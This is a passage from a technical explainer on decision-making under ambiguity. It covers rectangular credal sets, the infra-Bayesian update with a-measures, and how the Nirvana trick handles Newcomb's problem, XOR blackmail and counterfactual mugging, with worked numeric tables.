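in either order, so there is no imprecision about the result. After the agent survives the first stage, its probability of surviving the second is 0.9 or 0.7, depending on the order. A rectangular set has to let nature choose either number at each stage. Nature can then use the failure probability of 0.3 twice, and the worst case falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The best case rises to 0.81, so an exact probability of 0.63 has become a wide interval.

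Now suppose that an agent that survives the first stage may stop there and take a sure 0.8.

| | Order unknown but fixed | Nature chooses at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to continue, judged at the start | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Plan to stop, judged at the start | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Continue, judged after the first stage | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Stop, judged after the first stage | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The agent in the first column plans to continue. After surviving the first stage, it conditions both distributions, sees that its chance of surviving the second might be only 0.7, and stops. The agent in the second column plans to stop and does so. It is consistent, but it guarantees only 0.56, when it could have guaranteed 0.63 given what it knows about the stages.

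Epstein and Schneider acknowledge a similar drawback in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. In their version, between 15 and 45 of the 90 balls are black, and the agent will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow before learning its exact colour. The table gives the lower probability of winning each bet.

| | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news, original set | 0.50 | 0.67 |
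| After "not yellow" | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| After "yellow" | 1 | 1 |
| Before any news, rectangular set | 0.50 | 0.44 |

With the original set, the agent starts with the usual preference for "black or yellow". If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, it prefers "red or yellow", and if it learns that the ball is yellow, it is indifferent. The rectangular set removes this conflict by reversing the agent's initial preference, but the preference for "black or yellow" is one of the choices that maximin was supposed to explain. The rectangular set also allows the probability of red to be anything from 0.2 to 0.56, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The conflict depends on what the agent learns first. If it were going to learn whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular.

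Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings, but they defend rectangular sets in others. They distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences, which may also reflect how it reasons backwards from the future. On this view, the agent facing two stages can believe that exactly one of them has a failure probability of 0.3 and still rank its plans as if both might have it. This is coherent, but the agent still gives up the 0.07 by planning to stop.

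The defence is stronger when the agent's information is about one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider's example is a quantity that goes up or down by 1 in each period, where the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies in some interval around 1/2. If nothing links the chance in one period to the chance in the next, the rectangular set adds nothing the agent could have ruled out. Likewise, if each of the two stages could have a failure probability of 0.1 or 0.3 regardless of the other, 0.49 is the correct worst case.

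## How does infra-Bayesianism learn and still keep its plan?

Making a credal set rectangular keeps an agent consistent, but it can force the agent to give up something it knows. Infra-Bayesianism keeps the set as it is and changes the update rule instead. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (AXRP, 2021), developed the theory with Alexander Appel in a series of forum posts that began in 2020. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning (learning from the rewards that actions bring) for agents whose hypotheses need not include the truth. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the host, Daniel Filan, summed up its contribution as a coherent way to combine imprecise probability with an update rule and sequential decisions.

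### A world larger than the agent

Theories of Bayesian learning usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. This assumption is hard to satisfy when the agent is part of the world it is learning about, because a complete description of the world would have to include the agent. Kosoy points out that the problem would remain even if the agent were outside its environment, since the environment might contain computers that run longer calculations than the agent can.

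Realizability can fail however many hypotheses the agent has. Suppose a Bayesian agent forecasts a sequence of bits (0s and 1s), and a program in its environment runs the agent's forecasting rule and outputs whichever bit the rule gives the lower probability. The agent then gives each actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n bits together a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. If the agent initially gave the true environment probability w, it must give those bits a probability of at least w, because the true environment is certain to produce them. Therefore w is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so it must be zero.

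Now suppose that the program produces only the odd-numbered bits, and every even-numbered bit is 0. The agent can't predict the odd bits, but the even bits follow a simple rule. A precise hypothesis must assign probabilities to all the bits, so a mistake about the odd ones can count against a correct rule for the even ones.

For example, suppose the agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses. The first is that the even bits are all 0 and each odd bit has a 0.9 chance of being 1. The second is that every bit is a fair coin toss. The agent always thinks the next odd bit is more likely to be 1, so the program outputs 0 every time. Each pair of bits then has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis, which is right about the even bits, and 0.25 under the second. After ten pairs, the odds are about 9,500 to 1 in favour of coin tosses, and the agent gives the next even bit roughly a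 50% chance of being 1, although all ten even bits so far were 0. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that Bayesian agents can become confidently wrong in this way when none of their hypotheses is true.

A third hypothesis, in which the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are coin tosses, would fix the forecasts of the even bits. But an agent with these three hypotheses would also pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next odd bit is 1, and with this program every such ticket would lose.

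An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even-numbered bits of a sequence and leave the odd ones to nature, which infra-Bayesian writers call Murphy. One such hypothesis is the set of all distributions over sequences in which every even bit is 0. If the agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, it can guarantee an average of at least 1/2 per bit by guessing 0 for every even bit. It can guarantee an expected average of 3/4 if it also tosses a coin for each odd guess and nature cannot see the toss.

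Averaging over this set would only give the agent another precise hypothesis about the whole sequence.

### A-measures and infradistributions

When an agent conditions every member of a credal set on an observation, it loses two pieces of information. The first is how probable each member made the observation. If one distribution gave it a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, both stay in the set, with no record that the observation favoured one over the other by fifty to one. The second is what the agent could have expected to earn, under each member, if it had observed something else.

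An a-measure, short for affine measure, has room for both. It is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale of at least 0, and b is a constant of at least 0. The value that it gives to an option f is

λ E_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution H is a set of a-measures that values an option by the minimum over the set:

E_H[f] = min_{(λμ, b) ∈ H} (λ E_μ[f] + b).

A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every constant is 0.

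The theory takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The set must also be nonempty, closed and convex, and an option that always yields 0 must have a value of 0, and likewise for 1. The value must vary continuously with the rewards, which holds if the scales that matter for the minimum are bounded.

Kosoy and Appel also add to the set everything that would not lower the value of any option. This changes no decisions, but it ensures that two sets that give every option the same value count as the same hypothesis. Some additions give negative weight to some outcomes and include a constant large enough to compensate. These never affect an option's value, because some a-measure with no negative weights always attains the minimum.

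### The update, step by step

Let O be the event the agent observes, and let g be the reward its plan would have earned in the cases O excludes. The update has three steps.

1. Restrict each measure to O, so that it gives no weight to outcomes that the observation excludes.
2. Add to each constant the expected reward from the excluded cases, using the weights the measure had before the restriction.
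3. Rescale the whole set so that an option which pays 0 from now on is worth 0 and one which pays 1 from now on is worth 1.

With 1_O equal to 1 for outcomes in O and 0 for all others, the first two steps replace the pair

(λμ, b) with (λμ·1_O, b + λ E_μ[(1 − 1_O) g]).

For step 3, write V(f) for the value of an option f after the first two steps. The rescaled value is

(V(f) − V(0)) / (V(1) − V(0)).

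It is easy to see why the agent keeps its plan. The new pair values an option f at

λ E_μ[1_O f] + λ E_μ[(1 − 1_O) g] + b,

which is exactly the value that the old pair gave to the whole plan "f if O, otherwise g". This holds for every pair in the set, so it also holds for the minimum. V(f) is therefore the value that the agent gave this whole plan before it observed anything. Step 3 subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If two plans differ only in what to do after O, the agent ranks them the same way before and after it observes O.

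The guessing example, in which Y = 1 has probability 2/3 and the agent sees X before it guesses Y, illustrates the update. A correct guess scores 1 and a wrong guess scores 0. Suppose the agent sees X = 0, and had planned to guess 1 if X = 1. For any member of the credal set, let s be the probability that X = 0 and Y = 0, and t the probability that X = 0 and Y = 1. Here s can be anything from 0 to 1/3 and t anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability that X = 1 and Y = 1 is then 2/3 − t.

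The restricted measure gives weight s to Y = 0 and weight t to Y = 1. The constant is 2/3 − t, because the agent would have guessed 1 after X = 1 and been right with that probability. The values of the agent's options are then

guess 1: t + (2/3 − t) = 2/3,
toss a coin: (s + t)/2 + (2/3 − t) = 2/3 + (s − t)/2,
guess 0: s + (2/3 − t).

Guessing 1 is worth 2/3 whatever nature chose. The other two options are worth least when s = 0 and t = 2/3, where the coin is worth 1/3 and guessing 0 is worth nothing. Guessing 1 therefore has the highest worst-case value, so the agent keeps its plan.

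| Guess after X = 0 | Value before rescaling | Value after rescaling | Value if the agent conditions every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant prevents the mistake that conditioning caused. If nature sets t to 0, the whole 2/3 falls in the case where X = 1, and the agent gets credit through the constant for the correct guess it would have made there.

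The rescaled numbers are harder to interpret. For payoffs u₀ if Y = 0 and u₁ if Y = 1, the rescaled value is just u₁, so the agent acts as though Y = 1 were certain. Guessing 1 therefore gets a value of 1, even though the guess could be wrong. If the agent could swap its guess for a ticket, it would prefer one that pays 0.01 if Y = 1 to one that pays 1 if Y = 0. It would have made the same choice in advance, though the choice looks absurd as a belief about Y. A plan to take the ticket on Y = 0 after X = 0, and to guess 1 after X = 1, guarantees nothing, because Y might be 1 exactly when X is 0. So if this choice is a mistake, it comes from maximin and not from the update.

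### Payoffs that can no longer occur

The update needs the reward function and the agent's plan for cases that did not arise. An ordinary Bayesian can work out a posterior distribution first and decide later what to use it for, and people with different goals can share it. An infra-Bayesian agent can't separate the two. In the guessing example, what it should do after X = 0 depends on what it would have done after X = 1:

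| Plan for X = 1 | Value of guessing 1 now | Value of tossing a coin now | Value of guessing 0 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Guess 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The values are those before rescaling. In every row, the agent does best to make the guess it would have made after X = 1. The update therefore keeps the agent consistent with its plan, even if the plan is bad. An agent that had unwisely planned to guess 0 after X = 1 will also guess 0 after X = 0, and guarantee only 1/3.

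Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with 30 red balls among 90, makes the dependence on past payoffs more striking. In Epstein and Schneider's version, conditioning led the agent to switch from "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" once it learned that the ball was not yellow. Let k be the probability of black, which is between 1/6 and 1/2. Yellow then has a probability of 2/3 − k, and both bets would have paid 1 on yellow, so the infra-Bayesian update adds 2/3 − k to the constant. The values after the news are

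The probability of "red or yellow" is 1/3 + (2/3 − k) = 1 − k, which is at least 1/2, and the probability of "black or yellow" is k + (2/3 − k) = 2/3.

These are the values the bets had before the news, so the agent doesn't switch, even though its credal set is not rectangular.

Now suppose the bets had been on red alone and black alone. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent faces the same choice as before, between a ticket that pays on red and one that pays on black. But yellow would have paid nothing, so the constant is 0. The ticket on red is worth 1/3 and the one on black may be worth as little as 1/6, so the agent prefers red. Two agents with the same credal set, evidence and remaining payoffs can therefore make opposite choices purely because of what a yellow ball would have paid.

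In decision theory, consequentialism is the principle that only the outcomes still possible should matter. According to *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, an agent that is not neutral towards ambiguity must relax either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Infra-Bayesianism relaxes consequentialism. In the paper's laboratory experiment, the data rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects. The paper sorts people who depart from expected utility into three types. Resolute people stick to their plans, as an infra-Bayesian agent does. Naive people don't foresee that they will depart from their plans, while sophisticated people foresee it and plan around it.

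A critic can reasonably ask why an agent that knows the ball isn't yellow should care what its earlier self thought about yellow balls. Kosoy replies that one could ask the same about Bayes's rule, which also ties present beliefs to past ones. She adds that we judge a learning algorithm by how well it does from the standpoint of its prior, so an algorithm designed to meet that standard should stay consistent with that prior. She allows exceptions when an agent has reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning. Her answer is more convincing for the designer of a learner, who chooses a whole policy in advance, than for a person who has just seen the ball and never committed to a policy.

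The rule is older than infra-Bayesianism. Gilboa and Schmeidler described an equivalent one in 1993, without a-measures. In their version, the agent fixes an act h for the cases that an observation O excludes. After observing O, it ranks f above f′ if it previously ranked "f if O, otherwise h" above "f′ if O, otherwise h". Different choices of h lead to different rankings when preferences violate the Sure-Thing Principle. Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for letting h be the best possible outcome, which they considered suitably pessimistic. The observation then disappoints the agent, since any other would have brought the best outcome.

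They showed that, for a class of preferences, this choice of h is equivalent to keeping only the distributions that made the observation most probable and conditioning those. The urn is an example, because both bets would have paid the top prize on yellow. "Not yellow" is most probable if there are 45 black balls, and black then has a conditional probability of 45/75, or 0.6. After rescaling, the infra-Bayesian agent also values the ticket on black at 0.6 and the ticket on red at 0.4. Kosoy has acknowledged the equivalence and says her work with Appel is new mainly because it combines imprecise probability with reinforcement learning.

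Economists have also found consistent updates that don't need scales and constants. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) apply Bayes's rule to only some of the distributions in the set, chosen partly by the agent's preferences. In the guessing example, keeping the distributions under which X and Y are independent would be enough, because with these the agent still prefers to guess 1 after X = 0.

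Hanany and Klibanoff's approach in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* has a property they call closure, which means that an agent whose preferences belong to a given family still has preferences in that family after an update. The infra-Bayesian update lacks closure for credal sets but has it for the larger family of infradistributions, except where the rescaling would divide by zero. Both approaches make the agent's later state depend on more than its beliefs, Hanany and Klibanoff's through the selection of distributions and Kosoy and Appel's through the constants.

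### Weighted mixtures and unions

An agent with several infra-Bayesian hypotheses can combine them in two ways. In a weighted mixture, each hypothesis H_i has a weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1. Nature picks an a-measure from each hypothesis, but the weights are outside its control. The value of an option is then the weighted average of its worst cases:

Σ w_i E_{H_i}[f].

In a union, there are no weights. Nature picks the hypothesis as well as the a-measure within it, so the value of an option is the lowest of its worst cases:

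min_i E_{H_i}[f].

Aryal and colleagues call these classical and Knightian mixtures. The difference can change the agent's choice. Suppose option A has a worst-case value of 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, while option B has a worst-case value of 0.5 under both.

| | Worst case under H₁ | Worst case under H₂ | Mixture with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
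| Option B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The agent chooses A with the mixture and B with the union. With the mixture, it would switch to B if the weight of H₁ fell below 5/6. An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over its hypotheses applies the minimum only within each hypothesis, so it is less cautious than the word "maximin" suggests.

A weighted mixture also makes the agent ignore hypotheses under which nothing it does matters. Suppose the agent adds a third hypothesis, with a weight of 0.05, under which a disaster leaves it with 0 whatever it chooses. If it scales the other weights down to make room, the values of A and B fall to 0.513 and 0.475, and it still prefers A. If it added the same hypothesis to a union, every option would be worth 0, so it would have no reason to choose one over another.

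The two kinds of combination can be nested. In one test problem that Aryal and colleagues use, the agent has a prior over which of two actions gives more reward, but assigns no weights to whether its world is safe or contains a trap.

The agent learns by adjusting the weights. After an observation O, it updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies the hypothesis's weight by

V_i(1) − V_i(0),

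which is the difference, under that hypothesis, between earning 1 from now on and earning 0 from now on. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If a hypothesis is a single distribution, the excluded cases contribute the same amount to V_i(1) as to V_i(0), so the difference is the probability of O and this is Bayes's rule. In other cases the factor measures how much reward is still at stake. In the guessing example, the probability of X = 0 could be anything from 0 to 1, but the factor is 2/3.

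This lets an infra-Bayesian agent learn about the even bits without explaining the odd ones. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the even bits are all 0 and that they are fair coin tosses, both of which leave the odd bits to nature. For simplicity, suppose also that it bets only on the even bits and updates on them alone, since neither hypothesis gives it a reliable way to use the odd bits. After ten even bits have come up 0, the hypotheses' weights have been multiplied by 1 and 1/1024, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the correct rule. After the same ten even bits, the Bayesian agent with precise hypotheses had almost given up on the rule, because its version of the rule included a bad guess about the odd bits.

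If an even bit then came up 1, which has probability 0 under every distribution in the first hypothesis, nothing would be left at stake under that hypothesis. Its weight would fall to 0, and the agent would carry on with the coin tosses. If that hypothesis had been the agent's only one, step 3 would divide by zero, as Bayes's rule does after an event with zero probability.

A union is much harder to learn from because it has no weights to adjust. Suppose one member of the set gave the observation a probability of 0, and the agent's plan would have earned 0.3 under it. The update leaves this member in the set with a scale of 0 and a constant of 0.3, so the agent's guarantee still has to cover a member it knows is wrong. No option can then be worth more than 0.3 before rescaling, and the agent is indifferent between any two options that are worth at least 0.3 under all the other members.

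If the agent cannot describe the true environment, it's not obvious what it would mean to weight its hypotheses by probability. Kosoy replies that one of the hypotheses may still be a correct partial description of the environment. Several partial descriptions can be correct at once. For example, "every even bit is 0" and "every fourth bit is 0" are both true of the sequence above, so their weights can't be the probabilities of exclusive alternatives. It is more natural to read a weight as how much the agent cares about doing well if that description holds. Kosoy suggests giving less weight to more complex hypotheses, since an agent should expect them to take longer to learn.

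### Relation to credal sets and Bayes's rule

Updating a prior that is a credal set can produce a more general infradistribution. Suppose one distribution gives the observation a probability of 0.6 and says a coin will then certainly land tails, while another gives it a probability of 0.2 and says the coin will certainly land heads. The agent would have earned nothing without the observation, so both constants are 0. Rescaling gives the tails distribution a scale of 3 and the heads distribution a scale of 1.

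Kosoy uses a set of this kind to show how the agent's behaviour changes. The agent has $0.50, values money linearly, and can bet any part of it at even odds. If it bets x on heads, its value is the smaller of

3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x.

These are equal at x = 0.25, so the agent bets half its money and has a value of 0.75. With an ordinary credal set containing the same two outcomes, both scales would be 1 and the agent would not bet. More generally, an agent with a credal set and linear utility always does best by betting either everything it can or nothing, because its lowest expected payoff changes at a constant rate with the size of a bet on one side.

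The bet of $0.25 makes sense from the agent's standpoint before the observation. The agent stood to do worse under the distribution that made the observation unlikely, since it would probably end up with nothing. Betting on heads moves money to that case from the one where the agent was better off.

An infradistribution still gives a concave value, so the agent still likes to hedge, but the value need not satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence axiom. Adding 0.1 to every payoff adds 0.1 times λ to the value under each a-measure, and λ may differ between a-measures. Conversely, Kosoy and Appel prove that a way of valuing options comes from some infradistribution if it is concave and continuous, never lowers an option's value when its payoffs rise, and values a sure 0 at 0 and a sure 1 at 1.

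If the set contains a single distribution μ, the infra-Bayesian update is just Bayes's rule. The excluded cases contribute the same amount to every option, so step 3 subtracts it, and what remains is

E_μ[1_O f] / μ(O),

the ordinary conditional expectation. The plan g has dropped out. With more than one member this cancellation can fail, because the constant may differ from member to member and affect which of them attains the minimum.

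Bayes's rule also holds for a weighted mixture of single distributions. Aryal and colleagues checked this in their software by giving an ordinary Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent with one a-measure the same hypotheses about two slot-machine arms. In four environments, with the same random numbers, the two agents chose each arm with the same probabilities and fell short of the best arm's total reward by the same amount.

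For a credal set with many members, the update agrees with conditioning every member if all of them give the observation O the same positive probability and the plan the same expected reward in the cases O excludes. The update also ranks options in the same order as conditioning does if the set is rectangular and every member gives O a positive probability, because nature's choices after O then don't affect what the agent would have earned in the excluded cases. An agent whose uncertainty takes this form can condition every member and ignore those cases.

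## What if nature can predict the agent's policy?

In every game so far, nature could respond to the agent's policy by choosing the worst distribution in the credal set, but the policy never changed which distributions were in the set. These games leave out environments that predict what the agent will do and reward it for some policies and not others.

Learning theory usually leaves out this possibility too. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* uses a general model in which the probability of the next observation and reward can depend on the complete history of actions and observations, but not on the agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions. Two agents with the same history therefore face the same probabilities, even if they would act differently later. This model suits a slot machine, but Aryal and colleagues give examples that it doesn't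 suit, such as human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car will behave.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both ("two-boxing"). In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor is 99% accurate, and the boxes were sealed before the agent came in.

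Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. It recommends two-boxing, because the choice can't change what is in the boxes and taking both always yields $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on being chosen. One-boxing is strong evidence that the closed box is full, so its expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing.

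Aryal and colleagues use smaller stakes, with 1 in the open box and either 10 or 0 in the closed one. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box with the same probability that the agent's policy gives to one-boxing, but doesn't see which action the agent then takes. If the agent one-boxes 90% of the time, it earns an average of 9 when it one-boxes and 10 when it two-boxes. An ordinary learner compares these averages and two-boxes more often. The closed box is then full less often, but two-boxing still earns 1 more on average, so the learner ends up always two-boxing and earning only 1. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others that learners of this kind can converge only to ratifiable policies, which are policies that are best when the environment expects them. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here.

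A maximin agent does no better if its credal set only covers whether the closed box is full or empty. One-boxing could earn 0 and two-boxing earns at least 1, so the agent takes both boxes.

### The Nirvana trick

The agent would like a hypothesis that the predictor will predict its policy correctly. Kosoy explained on AXRP that it can't state this directly, because the hypotheses in reinforcement learning describe only how observations follow from actions. Infra-Bayesian writers get around this with a construction that they call the Nirvana trick:

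1. For each policy the agent might follow, build an environment with the prediction of that policy fixed in it. One environment fills the closed box, and the other leaves it empty.
2. If the agent acts against the prediction in its environment, set its reward to infinity. This outcome is called Nirvana.
3. Put all these environments in one set, and choose the policy with the highest minimum reward over the set.

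With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Environment that predicts one-boxing | Environment that predicts two-boxing | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Two-box | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Nature minimises the agent's reward, so it never picks an environment whose prediction fails. If the agent one-boxes, nature has to fill the closed box, and if the agent two-boxes, nature leaves it empty. The agent therefore one-boxes. Each environment in the set reacts only to actions, and the dependence on the policy comes entirely from nature's choice of environment.

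The infinite reward seems absurd as a belief about the world, but Kosoy argues that it is consistent with everything the agent will observe, since a perfect predictor never makes a mistake. The agent isn't hoping for the reward either, because it plans for the worst case, which is never a failed prediction.

This works only if nature minimises the agent's reward. An agent that put some probability on each of the two environments and averaged over them would value both policies at infinity and have no reason to prefer either. If nature maximised the agent's reward, it would always pick the environment with the wrong prediction, and both policies would again be worth infinity. With a maximising nature, a failed prediction would have to give a reward of minus infinity instead.

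### An imperfect predictor

If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the agent can no longer treat a failed prediction as impossible. Aryal and colleagues tested this case without infinite rewards by letting the agent's beliefs depend directly on its policy. Their predictor has an accuracy a between 0.5 and 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability

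p(2a − 1) + (1 − a).

This is a when the agent always one-boxes and 1 − a when it never does. One-boxing therefore earns 10a on average, and two-boxing earns

11(1 − a) + 1·a = 11 − 10a.

The two are equal when 20a = 11, or a = 0.55.

| Accuracy | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

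For any p, the average reward is 11 − 10a + p(20a − 11). This is a straight line in p, so a lottery over the two acts never has a higher average reward than the better act. When the accuracy is 0.55, the average reward is 5.5 for every p. The accuracy above which one-boxing is better depends on the stakes. With $1,000 and $1 million, it is 0.5005.

Aryal and colleagues ran their agent for 1,000 episodes at each of a range of predictor accuracies. It consistently chose the optimal policy, which was to two-box when the accuracy was below 0.55 and one-box when it was above. They report that the same approach was optimal in other prediction problems, including some where the best policy is to randomize.

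This tested the decision rule, not learning. The researchers gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and they say there was nothing for it to learn. The agent also had no Knightian uncertainty, so taking the minimum made no difference. Any program that calculated each policy's expected reward from the same information would have made the same choices.

### Is this evidential decision theory under another name?

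In Newcomb's problem, the Nirvana trick means ignoring the cases where the prediction is wrong and comparing the payoffs in the remaining cases. An evidential agent that is certain the predictor is right does the same. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, while evidential decision theory gets the causal structure wrong. But their experiment can't show this, since an evidential agent would use the same two formulas and switch between one-boxing and two-boxing at the same predictor accuracy.

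The theories differ when the agent observes something before it acts. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* compares them on a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner won't pay.

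Once the letter arrives, an evidential agent reasons that paying is evidence that there are no termites, so it pays. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. An owner with a policy of paying gets the letter 99% of the time and has an expected loss of

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

An owner who always refuses has an expected loss of $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent compares these two numbers and refuses. Nature can't gain by predicting the wrong policy, because the letter has some chance of arriving under either prediction, and the owner's response would then lead to Nirvana.

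Causal decision theory also refuses, so this problem doesn't separate it from the infra-Bayesian theory. Counterfactual mugging does. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

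and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that has already seen heads has only the loss of $100 to consider, so causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The Nirvana trick alone would not make the agent pay the mugger. If the agent conditioned both environments on heads, paying would have a worst case of −$100 and refusing a worst case of $0. It pays because the infra-Bayesian update also keeps the reward from the excluded case as a constant. After heads, each environment has a scale of 1/2, and the constant is $5,000 if the environment predicts that the agent pays and $0 if it predicts that the agent refuses. Leaving out the final rescaling, the values are:

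| Agent's choice after heads | Environment that predicts paying | Environment that predicts refusing | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | ∞ | $4,950 |
| Refuse | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

This answer is disputed for the same reason as the choice after learning that Ellsberg's ball is not yellow. The coin has landed heads, and paying now cannot bring the $10,000. Kosoy argues that before the toss, causal and evidential agents would commit to paying if they could, so they need an outside device to get a result that her agent reaches without one. As with the ball, this is a better argument for an agent's designer than for someone who has already seen the coin.

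An evidential agent that chose its whole policy before observing anything would also refuse the blackmailer and pay the mugger. So the objection is partly right, because much of the difference lies in when the agent evaluates its options. Choosing the policy that is best in advance is the central idea of updateless decision theory, an earlier proposal for problems like these. Kosoy claims that infra-Bayesianism is the first complete mathematical formalization of that idea. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* makes a similar comparison with the related functional decision theory, and says the advantage of the infra-Bayesian version is that a learning agent can run it as code.

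Causal decision theorists have their own reply. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation, whose choice does affect what is in the boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how far this reply works. In one of its games, the best policy in advance is to take no boxes, provided the agent and its simulation can't randomise independently. But a causal agent that gives some credence to being the real one still prefers to take a box.

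### Predictions that the agent never gets to test

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor leaves the larger one empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the larger one empty. The best policy is to take only the larger box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent with this policy always finds the larger box full and earns 11.

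If this agent sees an empty box, it can't use an ordinary conditional expectation to choose an action, because its own policy gives that event a probability of zero and the calculation would divide by zero. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* notes that evidential decision theory is ill-posed in such cases. The infra-Bayesian update still gives an answer. After it, the environment that predicts one-boxing on an empty box has a scale of 0 but keeps a constant of 11 for the full box the agent would have found. The environment that predicts two-boxing has a scale of 1 and a constant of 0.

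| Choice on seeing an empty box | Environment that predicts one-boxing | Environment that predicts two-boxing | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 11 | ∞ | 11 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The agent would take the empty box and leave the 1 behind, and the box is full because the agent is willing to do this. If it ever happened, it would refute the hypothesis that the predictor is perfect.

The trick fails if the predictor responds to the other half of the policy, for example by filling the larger box only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing that box full.

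| If empty | If full | Environment that predicts one-boxing when full | Environment that predicts two-boxing when full | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One-box | Two-box | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | One-box | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-box | Two-box | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Nature can now predict two-boxing whatever the agent's policy is. The box is then empty, so the agent never shows what it would have done with a full one, and the wrong prediction never leads to Nirvana. The agent is therefore indifferent between the last two policies in the table, although a real predictor would give it 10 for one and 1 for the other.

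Kosoy and Appel call the condition that excludes this case pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. Kosoy suggests that one could accept this as a test of which problems are fair, since one can always invent a problem that punishes one particular kind of agent, but she isn't sure it is the right test. The condition seems to exclude a problem that is easy to describe and has an obvious best policy.

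A little noise removes the difficulty. If there is some chance that the box is full even when the predictor expects two-boxing, the agent may prove the prediction wrong. Any positive chance of an infinite reward makes the expected reward infinite, so nature has to predict correctly. Kosoy also considers having the agent add the noise itself by sometimes taking an action it didn't intend. Learning algorithms often explore this way anyway, but she calls the solution a little hacky.

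### Contradictions instead of infinite rewards

Infinite rewards are awkward in a theory whose rewards otherwise lie between 0 and 1. *Belief functions and decision theory*, an early post in the infra-Bayesian series, uses them but says that giving the agent a reward of 1 forever after a failed prediction is mathematically cleaner. It also warns that this smaller reward may not deter nature if the agent has only a tiny chance of exposing the mistake or can do so only in the distant future.

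By 2021 Kosoy had another way to describe Nirvana. If the agent acts against the prediction, the set of possible next states is empty. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so the infinite reward now just means that the event is impossible.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems* develops this idea without infinite rewards. It allows the probabilities in a distribution to add to less than 1 and treats the missing part as the probability of a contradiction. The agent's losses are between 0 and 1, and nature tries to make the expected loss as large as possible. When the agent acts against a prediction, the probability of that history disappears, along with any loss it would have contributed, so nature has a reason to avoid contradictions.

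This is closely related to a-measures. If the remaining probabilities add up to m and μ is the distribution they form when rescaled, then with reward equal to 1 minus loss, the value is

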